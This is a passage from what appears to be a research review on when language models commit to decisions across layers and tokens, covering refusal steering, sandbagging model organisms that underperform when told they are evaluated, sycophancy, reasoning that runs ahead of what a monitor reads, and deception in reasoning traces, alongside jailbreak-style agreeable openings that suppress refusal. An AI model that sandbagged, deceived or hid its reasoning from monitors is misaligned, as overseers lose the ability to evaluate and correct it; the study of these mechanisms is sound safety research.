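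The wording of a refusal can still change when the decision to refuse does not. At layer 20, Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction to questions about itself that the model already refused to answer. It still refused, but words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 when they added random directions of the same size. In a related test, they strengthened the harmful-request features on neutral questions. Gemma then declined to explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

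Adding the direction later in the network, at layer 31 and 1.5 times its natural size, turned every reply into nonsense, although removing features at that layer still had a coherent effect. An added vector can push the state well outside its usual range, while removal can only take away what is present. Removal may therefore still work at a layer that is too late for addition at a given strength.

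### A sweep through 64 layers

Three layers give only a coarse profile. The sweep through Qwen3.5-VL-27B in *Question, Then Affirm* is finer, though it swaps states instead of removing anything. The study compares a statement with the same claim phrased as a question and followed by "Yes". In 13 cases the model refused the statement but answered the question, with or without the "Yes". Swapping in the statement's states at the final two positions closed this much of the first-token gap, as a median over those cases:

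| Layer | Relative depth | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | up to 0.38 | at most 0.03 |
| 33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 51 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Most of the rise occurs between layers 33 and 37 and between layers 45 and 51, with little change in the eight layers between. A second set of 14 cases shows the same pattern. Two increases don't suggest a single layer that settles whether the model refuses, although a median over so few prompts could produce such steps by chance.

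A refusal direction can predict the outcome before the swap has much effect. On prompts not used to compute it, the direction ranks a refused prompt above an answered one more than 95% of the time from layer 31 (depth 0.48) onward. At layer 33, the swap still closes only about a tenth of the gap. Part of the signal may be at other positions at that depth, and some of it seems to stay there for many more layers. In a separate test on seven prompts, swapping only the final position at layers 51 to 54 changed the model's decision on four prompts, while swapping all 22 positions from the punctuation mark onward changed it on all seven.

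The same study includes a test close to directional ablation at a single layer, 52 (a depth of 0.81). Adding the difference between the statement's states and those of the reaffirmed question restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. The part of this difference along the shift from statement to question restored it in 11. When the experimenters removed the refusal direction from that part, at the last two positions only, it restored refusal in one. The decision therefore still depended on the refusal direction at this depth, at least in these cases, which the experimenters selected because the model treated the two phrasings differently.

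| Model (layers) | Source | Intervention on refusal | Result by relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 chat models (18–80) | Arditi and colleagues | adding a direction at one layer | induces refusal at source layers from 0.26 to 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42) | Khindkar and Povarova | removing harmful-request features at one layer | almost nothing at 0.21, similar effects at 0.48 and 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B (64) | *Question, Then Affirm* | swapping the last two positions | almost nothing to 0.38, level from 0.80 |
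| Qwen3.5-VL-27B (64) | *Question, Then Affirm* | taking the direction out of an added difference | strong effect at 0.81, the only depth tested |

Addition works earlier than removal or swapping in this table, as one would expect from the formula for directional ablation. But the models differ between rows, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Deleting whole layers

When a direction is removed, the rest of the layer still runs, whereas deleting a layer passes its input unchanged to the next one. Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The models retained 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. Deleting a middle layer did more harm than swapping it with its neighbour.

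Deleting a layer can do large damage because later layers receive inputs they cannot use, even if the answer does not form in the deleted layer. Deleting the first layer does the most damage, leaving predictions spread over a wide range of tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so the first MLP block receives only the current token. Without the first layer, the rest of the network lacks the immediate context and receives inputs unlike any in training.

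Editing and whole-reply steering often work best in the middle layers, yet models can lose one of these layers with little harm. These results are compatible because the interventions change different things. Deleting a layer removes its own contribution but keeps everything earlier layers added to the state, while a steering vector or an edit puts something new into the state that every later layer can use.

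Lad and colleagues compare the second half of a network to a vote. Starting at about the midpoint, they find neurons that raise the probability of particular words. These neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the network, and neurons that lower probabilities outnumber them in the last few layers. Deleting one layer removes only a few votes, which rarely changes the result. But their figures are averages over all kinds of tokens, as they acknowledge. Much ordinary text is easy to predict, and deleting a layer that is essential for a few rare facts would hardly change the average.

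### Later layers make up for the loss

If the layers' contributions add up like votes, the remaining layers may be enough to produce the answer even if they don't respond to the deletion. In some cases they do respond. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on facts such as the sport that Honus Wagner played.

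They measured the importance of a layer in two ways. Its direct contribution is what its output adds to the answer's logit when the output matrix is applied to it, as in the logit lens. Its total effect is how far that logit changes when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts. If d_l is the direct contribution of layer l, and d′_l is its contribution after layer k has lost its own, then with the final normalisation held fixed

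total change ≈ −d_k + Σ (d′_l − d_l), summed over the layers after k

For most prompts and layers, removal lowered the answer's score by less than d_k, although one would expect a drop of at least d_k because removal can also disrupt later layers. The sum must then be positive, which means that later layers added more to the answer than before, or subtracted less.

Both effects occurred. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks normally lower the leading answer's logit, but after the removal they lowered it less. Suppose a layer directly adds 2 to the answer's logit. If removing it makes a later attention layer add 1 more and the MLP blocks subtract 0.5 less, the logit drops by only 0.5, and the experimenter would underestimate the layer's direct contribution by a factor of four.

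One possible cause of such backup is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. Lad and colleagues suspect that it makes GPT-2 more robust than Pythia. Dropout cannot fully explain the backup, however, because McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding from whole layers and factual prompts to single attention heads and general text, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from prompt to prompt, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Possibly 30% of it comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the state before it reaches the output matrix. Removing a head can make the state shorter, so the normalisation enlarges what remains. This share of the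 repair doesn't require any later layer to take over the missing head's function.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds that layers also counteract one another when nothing has been removed. The paper compares what each layer writes to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's contribution tends to point partly against that of the layer just before it, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions is about −0.2, so if the two are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Contributions from layers further apart don't show this opposition.

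Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Deleting a layer in these models should therefore remove some content that the next layer would have cancelled, which makes the deletion look less harmful than the size of the layer's output would suggest. This pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain why Lad and colleagues could delete layers from that model with so little damage. Backup and plain redundancy remain more likely causes there.

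### What a null result leaves open

When removing a component changes nothing, the component may be idle, other components may be doing the same job, or a later layer may have compensated for the loss. The component may also matter only in situations the test didn't include. Epifantsev and colleagues found an example of this when they gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions about hazardous topics with and without a list of lettered answers. The model often refused the open questions but almost always gave a letter when it had a list. Removing the refusal direction on the multiple-choice prompts left the probabilities of the letters essentially unchanged. Someone who had tested only that format might have concluded that the direction does nothing.

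They then removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a word that opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The rise in refusal is small, and was even smaller in Qwen3-8B, but it suggests that choosing a letter had been suppressing refusal. The correct letter becomes likely between layers 15 and 18 of 32, while on open questions the probability of the refusal word builds up over a much longer range of layers. The depth at which this model settles on its first word therefore depends on the question's format as well as its content.

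Compensation also affects the shape of a depth curve, because only layers above the removed one can respond, so more layers can make up for the loss of an early component than a late one. In Chinchilla, the direct contribution and the effect of removal agreed well only in the late layers. A curve based on removal will therefore tend to understate early components and place the important layers too late, except at the first layer, where deletion breaks the model. Experimenters can check for this by holding the later layers at their outputs from the ordinary run, so they can't compensate, or by removing a component together with its suspected backup. McGrath and colleagues note that removing both is needed to find out whether layer 20 replaces only layer 18's push toward the answer or also the features that other layers would have used.

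## One decision, several depths: the window between writing and reading

A single decision can span many layers if some write a signal into the residual stream and a later one reads it to produce the answer. Swaps, edits, steering vectors and ablations can then take effect at different depths while acting on the same decision. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used this idea in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* to derive a rule for the layers at which one correction is enough. They tested the rule on models that sandbag, meaning they underperform on purpose.

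### From the last write to the first commit

Tan and colleagues made sandbagging versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each version answers multiple-choice science questions well in an honest condition and badly in a sandbagging condition. Some are only prompted to answer wrongly. Others were fine-tuned to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. The rest were trained through reinforcement learning to answer wrongly when told in the prompt that they are being evaluated.

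The researchers ran 40 questions in both conditions and averaged the states at the last position. The difference between the two averages at a layer, scaled to length 1, is that layer's sandbagging axis v. Any state h then splits into two parts,

h = s v + h⊥

where the number s measures how far the state lies along the axis, and h⊥ contains everything else, including the answer. In their causal model, early layers pick up the cue for sandbagging and write it onto s. A later layer reads s along with the rest of the state and writes an answer letter into h⊥. From then on, nothing that affects the letter reads s.

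The correction overwrites s at one layer with its average honest value t, at every token position:

h ← h + (t − s) v

Directional ablation does the same with t = 0. To see where this can work, suppose that layer k adds w_k to s, and that the model computes its answer from the state after layer c. Overwriting s after layer l erases whatever earlier layers wrote, so for l ≤ c the value that the model reads is

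t + Σ w_k, summed over the layers after l, up to c

If no layer after l writes to s, the sum is zero and the model reads the honest value. A later write would put some of the sandbagging signal back. If l is greater than c, the letter is already in h⊥, where the correction can't reach it. One correction is therefore enough only if

layer of the last write ≤ l ≤ c

These layers form the intervention window, which can span many layers, a single one or none at all.

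Adding a fixed amount to s, by contrast, erases nothing, so the model reads that amount plus all the writes up to c, whichever layer receives the addition. An added vector can therefore go in before the last write, as long as later layers preserve it.

### A ten-layer illustration

The following network is invented for illustration. It keeps a value s at its last position, starting at 0. Layers 3 and 5 each read a cue from an earlier token and add 1 to s. Layer 8 writes "yes" if s exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise, in a direction separate from s. The network normally answers "yes", and the experimenter wants it to answer "no".

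| Method | Where it succeeds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| probe for s | from layer 3 | s is 1 after layer 3 and 2 after layer 5 |
| swapping in the whole state from a run with s = 0 | from layer 5 on | before that, layer 5 adds 1 again; from layer 8, the new state already contains "no" |
| overwriting s with 0 | after layers 5, 6 or 7 | from layer 8, "yes" is already there |
| adding −2 to s | anywhere up to layer 7 | s reaches 0 before layer 8 reads it |
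| weight edit that writes an extra −2 | any layer up to 7 | the same sum |
| removing s at every layer | works | shows no depth |
| logit lens | shows the answer from layer 8 | the output matrix can decode "yes" but not s |

So the measured depth of one decision ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 depending on the method, and none of the methods is wrong. The size of the intervention matters too. Adding −1 leaves s at 1 and doesn't change the answer at any layer, while adding −2 works at most layers. Deleting layer 3 or layer 5 alone also leaves s at 1, so neither deletion changes the answer, even though these two layers are the only source of the signal.

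After layer 8, s is still 2, and a probe reads it accurately even in layers where changing it has no effect. A large enough push toward the word "no" would still work there, because it acts on the answer, not the signal.

### Which disagreements the window explains

The gap that Wang and colleagues found between reading and steering in Qwen2.5-Omni fits the illustration well if the emotion stays in the stream after the model has used it. Added vectors and edits can work before the model has written the signal itself, so the window also explains why adding a refusal direction could work earlier than removing one, and why ROME succeeded at nearly every depth of GPT-J.

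Refusal and Billa's single answer words can likewise have different windows in the same network, if steering acts on a signal in the case of refusal and on the answer itself in the case of Billa's words.

The illustration has only one token position, so it alone can't explain why a swap at an input word stops working earlier than a swap at the last position. The rule extends to this case if we count attention as a reader. The window at the input word then closes once attention has copied the word's content to later tokens.

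The weak effect of early steering is harder to explain. In the illustration, adding −2 before layer 3 works as well as adding it after layer 7, but in Llama-3.3-70B, almost none of a difference added at layer 8 reached the last layer.

In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a vector written before layer 2 had a survival score of only 0.11 at the end of the network, while vectors written before layer 11 scored between 0.33 and 0.81. If a tenth of the −2 in the illustration survived, s would be 1.8 when layer 8 reads it, and the answer would stay "yes". Additions therefore also have a lower limit, set by what later layers do to the added vector rather than by the last write.

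In practice the two limits may lie close together. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how much each layer adds to the state when a prompt tells the model to show a trait such as sycophancy. They compared their results with the layers another team chose for steering three traits in three models. In eight of the nine combinations, the chosen layer was the last one with a large contribution from the prompt, or the one just after it. A vector taken from that layer contains nearly everything the prompt has added to the state, which could explain the match even though steering doesn't have to come after the last write.

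The window doesn't explain the backup that McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla, because no layer in the illustration responds to a change in another. It also doesn't predict the depth at which a particular model writes or reads a signal.

### Where the windows lay

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 33 runs: one prompted version of each model, and five fine-tuned and five reinforcement-trained versions, which differed in their random seeds. They scored a correction by the share of lost accuracy it recovered:

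R = (accuracy after correction − sandbagging accuracy) / (honest accuracy − sandbagging accuracy)

They used 20 questions to find the best layer in the upper two thirds of the network, then scored that layer on 100 other questions. The correction reached their threshold of R = 0.7 in 28 of the 33 runs, and the median recovery overall was 96%. Because they searched for the layer, this success rate shows that a suitable layer usually exists, but not that the rule can find it. Measuring where the windows open and close tests the rule more directly.

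| Model (layers) | Runs corrected at one layer | Earliest depth at which a window closes | Latest depth at which a window opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 9 of 11 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 11 of 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 8 of 11 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

In Llama, correcting layer 16 works in all eleven runs. Qwen and Mistral have no such layer, since some of their windows close before others open. One Qwen window covers only layers 10 and 11, and another only layers 22 and 23. The network and the task are the same in both, so architecture alone can't determine the window's depth. The random seed also matters. Of Mistral's five fine-tuned versions, two respond at layers 27 and 28, one responds only at layer 30, and two respond at no layer.

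The windows moved little when the questions changed. On a second set of science questions, 25 of the 33 runs passed at the layer chosen using the first set.

### Estimating when the model commits

To estimate where the letter enters h⊥, Tan and colleagues compared distances between states, ignoring the part along the sandbagging axis:

ρ = average distance between prompts with the same answer letter / average distance between prompts with different letters

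A ratio near 1 means h⊥ contains no trace of the letter yet. The ratio falls once the states cluster by letter, and the researchers placed the first commit at the layer where it dropped most from the previous layer. Some versions answered every question with the same letter, which left no pairs with different letters, so for those versions the researchers used the ratio from the honest condition.

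The ratio falls in the layer that writes the letter, one layer after the last state that a correction can usefully change. In the illustration, the ratio would fall at layer 8, but the window closes at layer 7. The window should therefore close one layer before the estimated commit. It closes exactly there in ten of the 28 successful runs and earlier in five. In the other 13, corrections still work past the estimated commit.

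The three fine-tuned Mistral versions with late windows are the clearest exceptions. Their windows open eleven layers after the estimated commit, so under the rule no single correction should work. Yet a single correction recovered 85 to 100% of the accuracy. One possible reason is that the model first works out the correct letter and later replaces it with a wrong one. If it replaced letters in a regular way, say A with B, states would cluster by the final letter long before the model had written it.

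The other edge of the window is also less strict than the rule implies. In 15 of the 28 runs, the window opens before the layer with the largest sandbagging write, and therefore before the last write. The derivation assumes that later layers write the same amount regardless of what has happened to s. If a layer writes only because the signal is already there, an early correction also prevents the later write.

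Across the 33 runs, the layer with the largest write still predicted the layer where the correction worked best, with a correlation of 0.84. The median best layer came one layer after the largest write. There is good evidence that corrections depend on when the model writes the signal, but much weaker evidence that they stop working at the estimated commit.

### When one layer writes both the intent and the answer

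The rule predicts that correcting a single layer will fail if the model keeps writing the signal after it starts forming the answer. This seems to have happened in one reinforcement-trained version of Qwen. Its largest write came at layer 24, also the estimated commit layer, and writing continued through layer 26. Correcting one layer recovered 44% of the accuracy, correcting five recovered 76%, and correcting all the tested layers recovered 95%.

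A layer can also write the intent and part of the answer in the same step, which Tan and colleagues call a fused write. Overwriting s before that layer doesn't last, because the layer writes the intent again. If s is overwritten afterwards, part of the answer is already in h⊥. In one fine-tuned Mistral version, the distance ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over fifteen layers, and the sandbagging writes were spread over the same range. Correcting every tested layer recovered only 16%.

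They also produced this condition deliberately with a method called circuit breaking. They retrained password-locked models so that, without the password, the layers between 30% and 80% of the model's depth pushed the whole state away from its original value. In all 15 such models, the correction failed at every layer, with a median recovery of 2%.

Fused writes are a plausible explanation, but training changed the state in many directions as well as changing the timing. A correction along one axis restores only one number, so it might fail even if the intent and the answer came from different layers. The estimates also don't always predict failure. In one Qwen version and one Mistral version, the largest write came nine or ten layers before the estimated commit, which suggests a wide window, but no single correction reached the threshold.

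### An opinion arrives before the answer

Writing and reading also happen at different depths in a behaviour that researchers did not install. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly on its own but gets wrong when the user states a wrong answer. They copied the last-position state from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it. For comparison, they also copied that state into a run with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped, which moved the correct answer from D to B, for example.

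When the answer letters were exchanged, the swap had almost no effect through layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so the answer letter reaches the last position at layer 17. When the prompt included an opinion, the swap began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12, so the opinion was present at the last position several layers before the answer. The effect grew gradually between layers 12 and 17, perhaps because an early swap removes only the information about the opinion that has reached that position so far.

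A few attention heads below layer 17 do most of this writing. When Chen and colleagues replaced the output of the four strongest heads with the same heads' output from the run without an opinion, the share of answers that followed the user's error fell from 100% to 13.5%.

These heads seem to write a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the option itself. Chen and colleagues moved the heads' output into unrelated trivia questions, where it raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as output from later answer heads did. A pointer would lose its meaning in a different prompt. This fits a process in which a later layer must read the pointer and work out the answer from it.

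### Answers that settle at one layer

Multiple-choice questions with lettered options have been the easiest way to study how abruptly the answer appears. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to rank the option letters at every layer, then found the layer where the average rank of the letter that ends up first improves most. The table gives that layer for each model, with the lens's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions.

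| Model (layers) | Layer | Relative depth | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 18 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 20 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B (36) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Granite-3.3-2B (40) | 32 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Any curve has a largest step, so the definition yields a layer even when the answer forms gradually. The size of the step is more informative. In Qwen, the winning letter's average rank on these questions went from 2.42 to 1.01, so nearly every answer had settled. In Llama, it went from 2.54 to 1.52, so the eventual winner was often not yet in first place.

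The layer was the same in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and it did not change with the number of options. Fine-tuning moved it in only one of eight comparisons. Accuracy rose more gradually from the same layer when the labels were Roman numerals. The pattern was also less distinct on maths problems with free-form answers.

For Llama, three kinds of measurement agree closely. Chen and colleagues number layers from 0, so their layer 17 is the eighteenth, the same one that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found with the lens. In nine of the eleven Llama runs that weren't circuit-broken, Tan and colleagues' distance ratio also put the commit at layer 17, apparently with the same numbering. This agreement is strong evidence that the lens isn't simply late in detecting these answers, though it comes from lettered answers at the last position, in two closely related versions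 of one model.

Chen and colleagues' data also help show whether averaging over prompts hides or creates a jump. Up to layer 16, swapping the state closed less than half of the gap for every prompt with exchanged letters. Within two more layers, the median fraction closed was above 0.66. Most prompts must therefore change over in the same two layers. The pattern also held in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

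Outside multiple choice, the evidence is mixed. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Wang and colleagues found that the emotion word ranked around 10,000th through layer 22 and in the top two at layer 23. For reasoning models, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a rise through the middle layers that often steepens near the end. Its tests of removing the answer's direction did not establish a universal late layer.

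Training may change where a model writes a signal more than where it reads one. When Chen and colleagues compared Llama before and after instruction tuning, the effect of the ten strongest opinion heads had more than doubled, while the answer heads had barely changed. This result and the layer that stayed stable under fine-tuning suggest that the end of the window could be easier to predict than its beginning, though the late Mistral windows are a clear exception.

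### Choosing between two documents

*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026), a smaller study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, traces a signal from the neurons that write it to its effect on the answer. Assefa and Cho gave models a question with two documents that support incompatible answers. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers, they computed the difference between the average state for answers from one document and the average state for answers from the other. At layer 13, this direction ranked an answer from the second document above one from the first more than 99% of the time. It followed the chosen document even when the documents swapped places.

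About 156 MLP neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14, distinguished the two choices. Assefa and Cho projected what these neurons write onto the source-choice direction, and this projection also separated the choices well. They then steered along the direction to test whether the model uses it. Pushing toward the second document changed 41 of the 97 answers that had come from the first, and pushing the other way changed 35 of 103. A random direction had almost no effect. The effect of steering was much smaller in Gemma 3 1B, where it changed 28 answers in 960 attempts, compared with 2 for a random direction.

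Assefa and Cho took their nearly perfect reading while the model was writing the answer, and states at the end of the prompt predicted the choice much less well. Part of the direction may therefore reflect the answer already written. They also steered only at layer 13, so their results show that the choice is readable and still changeable there, but not when it becomes fixed.

Whether the model mentions the conflict seems to depend on another signal, which was most readable at layer 17. Steering with two directions made Qwen report disagreement in 46 of 109 cases where it had ignored an instruction to do so. This signal lies deeper in the network than the choice of document, but it was clearest before the first word of the reply, whereas the choice was clearest at the answer itself. A model may therefore settle things in a different order across layers than across the text.

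## Commitment over the course of a reply

A model that writes a 300-token reply runs through all its layers 300 times, so a decision occurs at a particular point in the text as well as at a particular depth in the network. An intervention can come too late to change one word but early enough to change the next sentence. Each new token can also reinforce an earlier decision or reopen it.

### How a decision carries over to the next token

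A new token can use what the model computed at earlier positions in two ways. Through attention, each layer reads the states that entered that layer at earlier positions, so later tokens can use layer 20's output only from layer 21 upward. Through the text, the word that the model picks at the end of one pass enters the next pass at the first layer, where the whole network can use it. A decision that forms in a late layer therefore reaches the early layers only after the model has written a word that reflects it.

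Models also usually pick each word at random, in proportion to its predicted probability. The same input always produces the same internal states, but two replies to the same prompt can diverge at any word. The model's state before the first word can therefore determine only how likely each outcome is, and the actual outcome also depends on which words are picked.

### A reply that has begun agreeably

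Once a model has begun a reply to a harmful request agreeably, it tends to keep complying. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, measured how far into such a reply an intervention can still restore refusal. The main experiments used the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B and 100 requests. The agreeable opening can't affect the states at the prompt, which come before it, and a probe on those states still classified the requests as harmful. Kwon added the harmfulness direction at layer 12, over different parts of a window covering the opening words and the next 18 tokens.

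| Where Kwon added the direction | Replies in which refusal returned |
|---|---|
| first half of the window | 42% |
| whole window | 41% |
| second half, at double strength | 6% |
| first token alone | 9% |

Every row used the same layer, so the difference comes from the position in the text. By the second half of the window, the model was largely committed, in the sense that this intervention could do little to change its answer.

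The opening words matter more than the timing alone. When Kwon left them out and added the direction only to the tokens that followed, refusal returned in at most 3% of cases. The opening still influences later tokens through attention, which may be why a correction has to reach it. Adding the direction late also leaves fewer words in which a refusal could appear, so some decline was to be expected. In a separate run at the same layer and strength, the direction restored refusal in only 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same length.

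Kwon replaced the whole state at the start of the reply with the average state from harmful prompts, and refusal returned every time. It also returned every time in a control experiment that used the average state from harmless prompts, so the first result does not show that the harmful-prompt state specifically restores refusal. Inserting either state disrupted the reply, and this model defaults to refusing when that happens.

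Kwon also tested a better-targeted change, using the average difference between the model's states when it refuses and its states after an agreeable opening. Adding this difference on held-out requests restored refusal in 74% of cases when applied over the first half of the window, 78% over the whole window and 13% at the first token alone. A random vector of equal length, used as a control, never restored refusal. The early part of the reply therefore matters for a strong intervention as well as a weak one. Phi-3-mini, from another model family, showed the same pattern.

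Kwon also blocked attention from the early part of the reply to its opening. This restored refusal 21 percentage points more often than blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens, while blocking attention later in the reply had no effect. The early block also disrupted the continuation in the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. The opening's influence thus seems to come mostly from the ordinary tendency of language models to continue the text they have, with only a small contribution from safety training.

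The decision to refuse does not appear to be made in any single attention head. Kwon removed each of the 336 heads in turn on requests without an agreeable opening, and the refusal rate never changed, although the removals did alter the next-token scores. As with the Chinchilla ablations, this leaves open whether the decision is spread across many heads or other heads compensate for the missing one.

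### Choices readable before any reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found signs of the decision before the first word of that working. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests and descriptions of software tools, recorded whether the model called a tool, and trained probes to predict this at several points in the text. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Before any reasoning, the score at layer 20 was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The early and final readings agreed in over 80% of cases.

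The early probe reading may reflect the prompt more than a decision. The prompt determines whether an available tool suits the request, and one of the benchmarks includes both requests with a suitable tool and requests without one. A probe that only detected whether a tool was suitable would predict the model's choice well.

Steering tests this more directly. Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from the model's states before reasoning. They report that adding or subtracting it flipped 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, or 11 to 79% at the strongest setting in each condition. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. The unsteered model replied that it couldn't play songs. The steered model's reasoning led to a tool call that set the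 volume to 100.

These flips show that the direction affects the choice, but not that the choice was settled before the reasoning began, because the experimenters added the vector while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote. Steering also worked better when the model reasoned first, flipping 26 to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions at the strongest setting, compared with 18 to 29% without reasoning. If the reasoning only restated a settled decision, it shouldn't make steering more effective. The extra text may give the vector more chances to change the decision.

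How early a probe can read a model's answer depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models before they began reasoning. The probes' AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for spotting anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. On such problems, the model probably works out the answer as it writes.

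*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On easy recall questions, probes could read the final answer long before a monitor could infer it from the text. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. The models backtracked almost only in replies where the probes also showed a large change of answer. Boppana and colleagues then cut the reasoning short once a probe's confidence was high, which reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on the easy benchmark and 30% on the hard one, at similar accuracy. This result is better evidence of early commitment than a probe score alone, because the models gave much the same answers without the remaining text.

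### How deep the answer lies at each step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* measures commitment by both position in the reply and depth in the model's layers. At the end of each reasoning step, it uses the logit lens to check whether the correct answer has a probability above 0.3. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, this readout and the written text agreed on whether the model had reached the answer in only 62% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the readout had already stabilised while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy. Because the measure tracks only the correct answer, it would miss commitment to a wrong one.

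To test whether the late rise in the answer's probability across layers matters, the experimenters removed the answer token's direction at one layer and counted how often the model's final answer changed between right and wrong. These are four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark:

| Model | Benchmark | Depth 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 or 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | ProsQA (planning) | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
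| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | MATH-500 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | ProsQA | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |

The top row is consistent with late commitment, but the same model shows the opposite trend on maths problems. Each figure for the 32B model comes from 20 cases, so the 55% peak represents 11 answers.

The method also makes the peaks hard to interpret. The experimenters multiplied the component they subtracted by 1, 3, 5 or 10 and reported whichever factor changed the answer's probability most. A factor of 1 removes the component, while a factor of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. At the layer with the 55% peak, the subtraction made the model repeat fragments of the answer word in some ProsQA cases. Some of the changed answers therefore came from a malfunctioning model, so the peak is weak evidence of where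 the model normally commits to an answer.

A small exploratory study of coding agents also points to the late layers. *The Lever Is Late* (2026) examines runs in which Qwen3.6-27B kept working on a task and never issued the command to finish. A probe at around layer 23 of 64 could detect whether the task was done, but changing that signal didn't make the model stop. The finish command showed up in the logit lens only from about layer 51. Patching in late-layer states from a successful run on a matching task made the model issue the command in 5 of 12 cases, compared with none without the patch. Patching in an average of successful runs worked in only 3. The sample is only twelve cases from one model. The failure in the middle layers is also more informative than the late-layer success, because swapping states at the last position has more effect closer to the output in any network.

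### When deception becomes likely

A probability can show how far a partly written reply has committed the model. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, applied this idea to deception. They cut a reasoning trace after sentence k, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted the deceptive outcomes:

p(k) = deceptive continuations after sentence k / all continuations after sentence k

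In this study, a commitment juncture is a sentence that raises p by more than 0.3. The traces came from four reasoning models in five settings where deception is advantageous, such as a bluffing card game and used-car sales. No prompt contained an instruction to deceive.

In deceptive traces with a juncture, the first juncture came 57 to 67% of the way through on average, depending on the model. That is only moderately late, since junctures scattered at random would average about 50%. Only 16 to 58% of deceptive traces had a juncture. In the others, the probability must have risen more gradually or been high from the start.

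Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which the model had produced both an honest and a deceptive reply, which favours finding decisions made during the reasoning. Both replies start from the same prompt, so the model's state before the first word is identical and can't determine which one follows. The tool-use study included requests where the choice was obvious, which may largely explain why its decisions appear so early.

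"Point of no return" is also too strong a name for these junctures. A rise from 0.2 to 0.55 would qualify and still leave nearly half of the continuations honest. In one test, Merrill and Srivastava stopped just before a juncture and steered a 7-billion-parameter model towards honesty for only the next 50 tokens. Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They suggest that the model can commit to deceiving again once the steering ends, so even a short correction that comes early enough can fail to last. The labels are also imperfect, because any advice off the shortest path in a maze game counts as deceptive, even if the model made an honest mistake.

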